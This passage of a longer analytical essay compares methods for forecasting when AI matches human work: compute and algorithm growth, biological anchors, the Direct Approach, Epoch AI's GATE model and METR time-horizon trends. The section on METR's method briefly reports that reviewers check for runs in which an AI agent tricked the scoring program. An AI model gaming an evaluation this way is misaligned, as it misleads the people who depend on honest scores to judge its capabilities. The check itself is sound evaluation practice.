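Suppose compute grows 5x a year and capability grows 25x. If a modeller assumes capability is proportional to compute, the remaining 5x is attributed to algorithms. If the modeller assumes capability grows with the square of compute, compute accounts for all 25x. Both formulas fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differ once compute growth falls to 2x a year. The first gives capability growth of 2 × 5 = 10x a year, so a further 1,000-fold gain takes 3 years. The second gives 2 × 2 = 4x a year, so the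 same gain takes about 5 years. If the second formula is right, the first counts growth that came from compute as algorithmic progress and projects it to continue after compute growth slows.

The same paper also suggests a less pessimistic reading. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If less compute were coming, they might look for algorithms that work better at a fixed size. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, and GATE, like most models, leaves out this possibility and uses a single multiplier.

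### What a compute slowdown would do

Algorithms also depend on compute because researchers need experiments to find them. Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast on this link. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a short adjustment period, the result is

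growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research and training compute

Here e is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the percentage gain in algorithms from 1% more experimental compute. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (These are rates on a logarithmic scale, so half of 4x a year is 2x.)

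To check that e is roughly constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the compute changes. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, and e is about 0.45. The line flattens a little at the top, and they don't regard two families as decisive.

The projection of future compute follows OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and then holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute stays on its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. A time horizon of one month at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow period. A one-week horizon at 50%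 success is only two years late, though the delay becomes seven years if e falls as compute grows, which would fit the flattening.

The delays are more useful than the dates, which extend a trend that doubles every seven months even though reasoning models have been improving faster than that. The assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress is also doubtful. Adding human researchers to the formula changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research could change it much more. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic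 on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Even if the number is wrong, Anthropic's models have been improving faster without its training compute growing any faster.

The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow 1,000-fold at constant rates in three cases we chose. The slow case combines Kwa's compute growth rate for 2030 with the 2.1x algorithmic progress estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. The central case uses Kwa's compute growth rate to 2029 and the 3.5x algorithmic progress estimate from Whitfill and colleagues. The fast case uses Epoch AI's figures for both inputs.

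| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to gain 3 orders of magnitude | Years with compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2x | 2.1x | 4.2x | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| Central | 2.6x | 3.5x | 9.1x | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Fast | 5x | 6x | 30x | 2.0 | 4.3 |

The uncertainty about algorithms alone is wider than the table shows. If compute grows 2.6x a year, the time falls from 7.2 years to 1.4 years across Epoch AI's range of 1x to 50x for algorithms.

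In the central case, a slowdown after 2029 barely affects a gain of three orders of magnitude, because most of the gain comes earlier. But a gain of six orders of magnitude, starting in January 2027, takes 6.3 years at constant rates, 6.7 if compute follows Kwa's path while algorithms keep improving at 3.5x, and 7.7 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute. A modeller who treats the two inputs as independent therefore misses most of the delay, and misses more of it for work that requires more compute.

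## Estimating how much compute a kind of work requires

In the central case above, each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays the parity date by about a year, so the wide range of published requirements is worrying. Epoch AI reports that the requirements in Cotra's 2020 forecast alone run from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP. Modellers have tried to derive the requirement from the human brain and from scaling laws.

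### Biological anchors

Cotra started from the brain because it is the only system known to be able to do the full range of human work. In a 2020 estimate that many modellers use, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith put the brain's processing at the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. A person reaches the age of 32 in about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^24 operations by that age. If machines learned as efficiently as children, 10^24 operations would be enough to train one.

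This is the lifetime anchor, one of six "biological anchors" that Epoch AI describes in its guide to the report. The table gives Cotra's approximate median for each anchor and the probability she assigned to that anchor.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's processing power, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
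| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's processing power, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's processing power, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

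The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The lifetime median is four orders of magnitude above the raw 10^24, mainly to allow for artificial networks learning less efficiently than children do.

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they come from a multiplication:

training compute = (operations per second of the model's thinking) × (seconds of thinking per piece of feedback) × (pieces of feedback needed)

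The first quantity is based on the brain. The second is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The third is based on scaling laws and grows with the size of the network. A horizon 1,000 times as long raises the compute requirement 1,000-fold, which explains most of the difference between the three medians.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each compute requirement, assuming the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years as algorithms improved. Cotra recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that this gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The cumulative weight, starting from the smallest requirement, passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median date depends heavily on the guess that useful feedback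 takes hours or days.

The requirements assume 2020 architectures and algorithms, as Ahuja and Schmidt note in their study of the evolution anchor, so a modeller can't compare them directly with the compute used in a recent training run. If algorithms had improved 3x a year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is past the lifetime anchor and a little over five orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon one. AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so passing the lifetime anchor is some evidence against that anchor, but not evidence about the others.

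Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejects the whole method and expects AI earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He argues that machines will use computation so differently from brains that the brain's total doesn't indicate how much they will need. The evolution anchor is also not a safe upper bound, because it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but omits the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in.

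Defenders of the brain comparison point to cases where it worked. The appendix to *GATE* cites Moravec's 1976 estimate that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual cortex. At the usual rate of hardware progress, machines would close that gap in around 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive by about 2016. This one success in perception doesn't show that the brain is a good guide to legal work. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective defends the comparison more broadly. It argues that progress since 2020 has come from compute, and that the anchors fit both how far AI has improved and how far it still seems to have to go, though the claim about fit rests on an impression.

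A more useful reply, from a commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, is that Cotra's model can do without the brain figures. The valuable part of the model is that it separates the compute requirement from spending, hardware prices and algorithms. A modeller who distrusts the brain figures can use a requirement estimated another way.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) looked for such a replacement in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They object that Cotra's distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that biological anchors predict only human-level AI, with no intermediate milestones that anyone could check. Their "Direct Approach" estimates the compute at which an expert could no longer tell a model's work from a person's.

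It begins with a scaling law that the AI company DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model is because human text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's fit gave A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the modeller can find the N and D that give the lowest error for any compute budget.

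The next step is to interpret the reducible error, L − E. Imagine a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. L − E is the average evidence that judge gains from each token, so a smaller value means a longer wait for a verdict. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches 90% confidence after about 1.76 / (L − E) tokens. Human judges are slower, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they are slower by a constant multiple, the slowdown factor s:

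k = s × 1.76 / (L − E)

A model's "k-performance" is the number of tokens, k, that a human judge needs to distinguish its text from a human's. According to Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, halving the reducible error doubles the time the judge needs.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model, for example, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a reducible error of about 0.25. A perfect judge would identify its writing after 7 tokens, and a judge 53 times slower would need about 380, or a few paragraphs.

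Finally, the modeller chooses the k that the work requires. Barnett and Besiroglu use chess to explain the choice. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and hardly any game lasts that long, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. But a program doesn't have to imitate people to play well, since it can play Go superbly in a style no human would use. The Direct Approach therefore gives an upper bound on the compute required, because developers may find ways to do the work that take less compute than imitating people.

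Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, as the task for transformative AI. An internal poll produced a default 80% interval for k of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. A poll also set the slowdown factor, with a median of 53.1 and a 15th-to-85th percentile range of 9.84 to 290. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective parameter.

Small disagreements about either number have enormous consequences. Under DeepMind's law, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by only about 30%, so multiplying k by ten takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. With the slowdown factor fixed at its median, the formula gives these requirements:

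| Length the model must sustain | Requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens (low end of the interval) | 2 × 10^28 |
| 5,600 tokens (average paper) | 2 × 10^31 |
| 222,000 tokens (high end of the interval) | 5 × 10^41 |

Uncertainty about k alone thus covers about 13 orders of magnitude. A sharper judge makes the test harder to pass. If people were only 10 times slower than a perfect judge, every figure in the table would rise by nearly five orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for both speed and accuracy.

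The scaling law is also uncertain. Epoch AI researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data in 2024 and found that the published formula didn't fit it. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reran one version of the Direct Approach with the corrected values, which lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

Epoch AI makes two adjustments before turning the requirements into dates. It lowers the probability of values close to 10^25 FLOP, because training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. Since the method gives an upper bound, Epoch also shrinks each requirement's distance from 10^25 to five-sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^35 becomes about 10^32. The five-sevenths figure is a judgement. With the default growth rates, the median date is 2029.

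Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, fairly describes the result as only a conditional forecast of an upper bound. Barnett claims even less for his framework in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. His central estimate is 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms, but he says the framework will most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI. He proposed it because he thought the existing models were probably worse.

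### Why low prediction error need not mean competence

The Direct Approach assumes that a model is as competent as an expert if nobody can distinguish its work from the expert's. This is hard to dispute when the match is perfect, but real models fall well short of that, and the scaling law describes their error on text other than the expert's work.

DeepMind fitted its scaling law to internet text, most of which is not expert work. A model that imitated this text perfectly would also reproduce its bad legal advice and broken code. Another commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* points out that the formula does not include data quality. If developers have already used most of the scientific papers they can get, adding other text could keep lowering the average error without making the model better at science. Barnett agrees that the approach needs scaling laws for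 more relevant text.

The average also doesn't distinguish the errors that matter from those that don't. Most tokens in a program are routine, so a model can predict nearly all of them correctly and still get the one line wrong that makes the program fail. Human prediction error is also an awkward benchmark, because language models have long been better than humans at guessing the next word, including models that could do hardly any professional work. A modeller who set the requirement at human-level prediction error would have forecast a date for parity that passed years ago.

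Some jobs also involve more than writing. Barnett treats research as producing papers, arguing that a good, honest paper implies that somebody did the experiments. But a model trained on papers could learn to describe an experiment without being able to run one.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by predicting benchmark scores directly from training compute, without using prediction error. They find that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Benchmark scores are closer to what a parity model needs, but the modeller still has to decide what score corresponds to doing the job. The power law also covers only the first stage of training, and developers now improve their models'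 coding heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than imitation.

### From a threshold to a share of tasks

Both methods give a single threshold, which implies that AI can do none of the work just below it and all of the work just above it. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) instead spreads automation over a range of effective compute. In the model, AI can do every task once effective compute reaches the full requirement, which Davidson's median estimate puts at 10^36 FLOP. AI begins to have a significant economic effect at a lower level, and the number of orders of magnitude between the two levels is called the "FLOP gap". A wider gap makes automation more gradual.

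*GATE* adopts this idea and turns it into a formula. Between the two points,

share of tasks automated = f + (1 − f) × (log10 C − log10 T + Δ) / Δ

where C is effective compute, T is the compute that full automation requires, Δ is the FLOP gap and f is the share of tasks that AI can already do. Below the gap the share stays at f, and above T it is 100%.

By default, f is 10% (range 5% to 20%) and T is 10^36.5 FLOP (10^33 to 10^41). The model sets the gap as a fraction of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The appendix gives the default fraction as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.55, the gap is about six orders of magnitude, so automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further order of magnitude adds 15% of all tasks. At the central growth rate above, crossing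 the gap takes a little over six years.

The next table varies T across the model's range and keeps the fraction at 0.55.

| Compute for full automation (T) | Automation starts to rise at | Share automated at 10^33 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 100% |
| 10^36.5 | 10^30.6 | 47% |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 14% |

Within the model's own range, the same amount of effective compute can therefore automate the whole economy or barely change it. These numbers also lack independent support. The default for T is a rough central estimate from Cotra's report, and its range comes from the same distribution. If GATE and the biological anchors give similar dates, it is partly because they share a compute requirement. For the FLOP gap, the appendix describes its evidence as weak and relies on general expectations that AI could automate many more tasks within about a decade.

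Unlike simpler models, *GATE* includes the trade-off between training a model and running it. By default, a hundredfold increase in the compute spent on running a model can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. This lets AI do tasks whose training requirement is up to about 300 times the largest training run, but at a higher running cost. Even with a large enough model, the hardest tasks need about 10^24 FLOP a year for each human worker replaced. At the 5 × 10^17 operations per dollar assumed earlier, and without better algorithms, that costs $2 million a year, so such a system would meet the compute requirement but fail a parity test that includes price.

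The omissions are more serious for anyone who wants separate dates for manual and cognitive work. According to the model's documentation, leaving out the availability, cost and quality of data could make the timelines too optimistic, particularly for work that depends on a physical body. The model also ranks all tasks on one scale of complexity, without separating manual from cognitive work. Epoch AI says in its launch post for *GATE* that *GATE* assumes AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, when in practice many tasks would need robots. Epoch AI gives this as one reason for some unrealistic results, such as a default run in which the world immediately spends 20% of its output on AI.

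Using one measure of effective compute causes another problem. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph finding that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. If runs stopped growing at 10^31, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 5.5 orders of magnitude to reach the default T. The appendix describes about four orders of magnitude as a reasonable expectation.

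A reviewer of GATE raised a different concern, about how human and AI labour combine. The model assumes that the degree to which they depend on each other stays constant, but an AI that helps experienced staff today may supervise or replace them later. The reviewer still recommended publication and praised the model's treatment of economic bottlenecks.

Epoch AI advises using GATE's conditional forecasts for broad patterns, since the exact numbers are much less reliable. The software can also fail to find the best solution, so users should check that a surprising result still appears when they change the settings slightly.

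### A separate requirement for each kind of work

Software engineering, other computer work and household manipulation presumably require different levels of effective compute, and the modellers mostly accept this. *GATE* could use any function linking compute to automation, but its documentation argues that separating physical from cognitive tasks would take a lot of computation and be highly speculative without good measurements. Barnett and Besiroglu say that every task needs its own k, which for many tasks can only be estimated by intuition.

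Each method lets the modeller set a separate compute requirement for each kind of work. With biological anchors, the modeller can choose a horizon length for each kind. Code would have a shorter horizon than a contract, for example, because it gives feedback within minutes and a contract may need days of review. The modeller can choose a length of output in the Direct Approach and a position in the order of automation in GATE. The table applies all three methods with illustrative choices.

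| Kind of work | Biological anchors | Direct Approach | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Short horizon: 10^31 | 10,000 tokens of code: 10^33 | 30% of tasks automated: 10^31.9 |
| Other computer work | Medium horizon: 3 × 10^34 | 5,000-token memo: 10^31 | 70% of tasks automated: 10^34.5 |
| Household manipulation | Short horizon: 10^31 | No suitable scaling law | 100% of tasks automated: 10^36.5 |

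The methods disagree even about the order. The Direct Approach puts the memo before the code because the memo is shorter, although code is much easier to check. For code the bound also looks far too loose, since current models write working programs longer than 10,000 tokens after training on much less than 10^33 FLOP of effective compute. Biological anchors put housework level with software, because a robot finds out within seconds that it has dropped a plate. Robots lag well behind, which suggests that something other than compute is holding them back. GATE puts housework last only because the table does, as the model has no way to choose the positions. (The columns also assume algorithms from different years, which can shift them by an order of magnitude or more.)

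Existing systems can narrow these ranges, mostly by raising the lower end. If a training run of a given size doesn't produce a system that passes the test, the requirement is probably higher. A modeller can apply Epoch AI's adjustment for past training runs to each kind of work separately. This works better for software than for housework, because developers have generally trained robot models with far less compute than frontier language models. A robot's failure to make a bed is therefore weak evidence of what a larger run would achieve.

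AI's past successes could help calibrate the method. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest predicting the compute needed to master noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing the predictions with the compute that successful programs actually used. But games have clear rules and a definite winner, so a method that worked for them might still fail on work that lacks these, such as writing a legal memo. For software, a modeller can also use partial successes, because programming tasks take anywhere from minutes to months and testers can record how long a task AI can complete.

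## Extrapolating the length of task AI can complete

A modeller who distrusts every estimate of the compute requirement can do without one. The alternative is to fit a trend to what AI systems have already achieved, choose the level that counts as parity, and extend the trend until it reaches that level. Time horizons suit this method because their unit is hours of human work. The formula is the same division as before, with doublings in place of orders of magnitude:

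time to parity = log2(required horizon / current horizon) × doubling time

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. AI agents then attempt each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools, and a program scores the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.

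For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log2(t / h)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. An AI with a two-hour horizon should succeed about 77% of the time on half-hour tasks and 23% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

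The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. With β at 0.6, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when METR first tested it. By the same arithmetic, a 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

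The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon has an average success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task.

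METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the codebase might need much less time. The software test defined earlier uses assignments from working codebases, so an AI with a one-month horizon on METR's scale could still fall short of an engineer who has worked on the same system for years.

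### The latest values and the measurement ceiling

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

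The estimated speed of this growth depends on where the trend line starts. Kwa, West and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days for models released since 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably slightly too short. Later estimates cluster around four months, or a factor of 8 a year.

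The recent values are also the least certain. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually fails, and it was running out of them. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, which is nearly a year of progress at the fastest rate and more than two years at the slowest. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because only 5 of the 31 were measured with people and the rest were estimated.

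METR extended the range in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The article also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

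Human time may not be an even scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises close to steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The length of task the best models could complete rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, so some of the speed of growth in the series that begins in 2024 may come from the range where difficulty hardly rises.

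### From a horizon to a date

A work-month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour work-year. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log2(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings. Counting from April 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon in about February 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days (10 months in total), or about April 2028 if each takes seven months (24 months in total).

The table repeats the calculation for longer targets.

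| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 30 months | 41 months | 72 months |

Making the required horizon ten times longer adds about 10 months to the wait at the fastest growth rate and 23 at the slowest. The choice of doubling time changes the wait by 14 months for a one-month threshold and by three and a half years for a ten-year threshold. A modeller who sets a demanding threshold therefore needs a better estimate of the growth rate and has to assume that rate will hold for longer.

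Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the forecast date by 6 to 14 months. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, so it needs two more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach a work-month. The 80% horizon is the right one for the software test if the median engineer finishes four out of five month-long assignments. METR's data can't show whether that is true, because its task lengths leave out the people who failed.

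Extending a performance trend also assumes that the inputs behind it keep growing as they did. As a rough check, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the horizon by 0.45%. At that rate, a one-month horizon would need 2.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute than a 16-hour one, which takes about 28 months in the central case from earlier. This is longer than any figure in the table's first row because compute grows more slowly in the central case than it did in the years that produced the trend. The 0.45% estimate comes from older models and doesn't include the extra gains from reasoning training, so 28 months may be too long.

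### Levels and growth rates in different kinds of work

METR's tasks are almost all software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The most direct evidence for forecasting separate dates for other kinds of work is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applies the same method to existing benchmarks. Many of these publish only an overall score for each AI, so METR assumed that β was 0.6, as in its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the score. It used annotations or estimates where nobody had timed people. These approximations make each result noisy, so the pattern across domains is more reliable than any single figure.

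| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Science questions, maths contests and competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter, or a minute or two | Similar to software |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Not comparable, since METR used a different method | About 20 months |
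| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Time horizons grew quickly in all the intellectual domains, not just software. The horizon for operating a computer by clicking and typing was 50 times shorter than the one for software, a lag of about two years (5.6 doublings at four months each). If the lag persists, professional work that depends on graphical programs should reach a given horizon about two years after software engineering does. But the lag could shrink suddenly. On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena.

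Driving is the only physical activity with a growth rate in METR's summary, and the rate is far lower than for software. For driving, METR used the time between failures instead of fitting a curve to tasks of different lengths. At one doubling every 20 months, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months at the software rate. If household robots improved as slowly as Tesla's software, the robot that fails once a day would need about nine years to reach one failure in 50 days. Driving is a poor stand-in for folding laundry, but the calculation shows how much a forecast date for physical work could change if the modeller borrowed the wrong growth rate.

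There is less evidence for robots themselves. METR wants results on individual tasks from several benchmarks, including RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, to test how strongly task length predicts difficulty. A horizon is not very informative if length and difficulty are unrelated, as METR found with video. GPT-4o's accuracy on one video benchmark fell only 10% between the shortest clips and the longest, which were up to an hour long. Similarly, a ten-second task with a slippery glass might be harder for a robot than twenty minutes of vacuuming.

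METR saw no clear slowdown in any domain, though this may partly reflect which domains have benchmarks. Researchers tend to build tests that are cheap to run and easy to score, and developers can train AI on such tasks by reinforcement learning. Few benchmarks test the skills of managers or nurses. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. As an extreme example, Epoch AI notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, but fails at some computer tasks that take people a couple of minutes.

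### What has been measured since

The newest evidence from real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

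Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of forecasts based on METR's chart, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for comparable models are 33 and 41 times longer, even though the OpenAI figure has been adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam acknowledges that experts who know the work can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but that would explain only part of the gap. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

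Whether growth looks slow depends on the success rate required. A rough fit of METR's curve to the middle of each of OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. In the same fit, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the two groups, so they are only indicative. On this reading, agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing at a fair number of short ones. The 80% figures are more relevant to a parity test that requires AI to match human reliability, and they support later dates.

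METR's November update points to a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both kinds of work are hard to check automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had already criticised METR for using contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of people. The objection to the tasks now looks stronger because companies have published results from their own work.

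How much these errors delay a forecast date depends on their type. If METR's tasks are ten times easier than real ones at every date, parity arrives 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 23 months, later. If real-world horizons also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer as the threshold rises. A work-month at 80% success is 9.3 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes, which would take between 27 months and five and a half years at METR's rates.

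### Whether each doubling gets easier

So far every doubling has taken the same time, which is exponential growth. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The main argument for exponential growth is that it fits the data. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which is a kind of superexponential. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which eventually levels off, because the data showed no slowing that could be used to estimate where the plateau would be. An exponential also needs only a starting point and a rate, so modellers have less to guess.

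The AI Futures Project has given several reasons for expecting superexponential growth. One is that the trend has already sped up since 2024. Another is that extending the horizon may require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. Going from one-hour to one-day projects may require an AI to learn planning and recovery from its own mistakes, but an engineer who can manage a one-year project needs few new abilities to manage a two-year one. A third is that if AI one day matches people at tasks of every length, its horizon will by definition be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity.

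None of these arguments settles what happens in the next few doublings. The speed-up since 2024 may come from the switch to reasoning models, and a one-off change like that could speed up growth for a while without making each doubling easier than the last. The argument about skills is plausible for very long tasks, but Fithian's results don't support it over the lengths METR had tested, since above 30 minutes each doubling of length adds roughly the same difficulty. The argument from the definition is sound, but it doesn't establish when growth becomes superexponential, which could happen only near the end, after years of exponential growth.

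### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 extrapolated from METR's 80% horizons to estimate when AI would reach the horizon assumed necessary for a "superhuman coder" (a milestone similar to the Automated Coder). Some simulations used an exponential trend, but many used a superexponential one, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. A second version started from a machine-learning research benchmark instead and added time for the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

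In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His main objection was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

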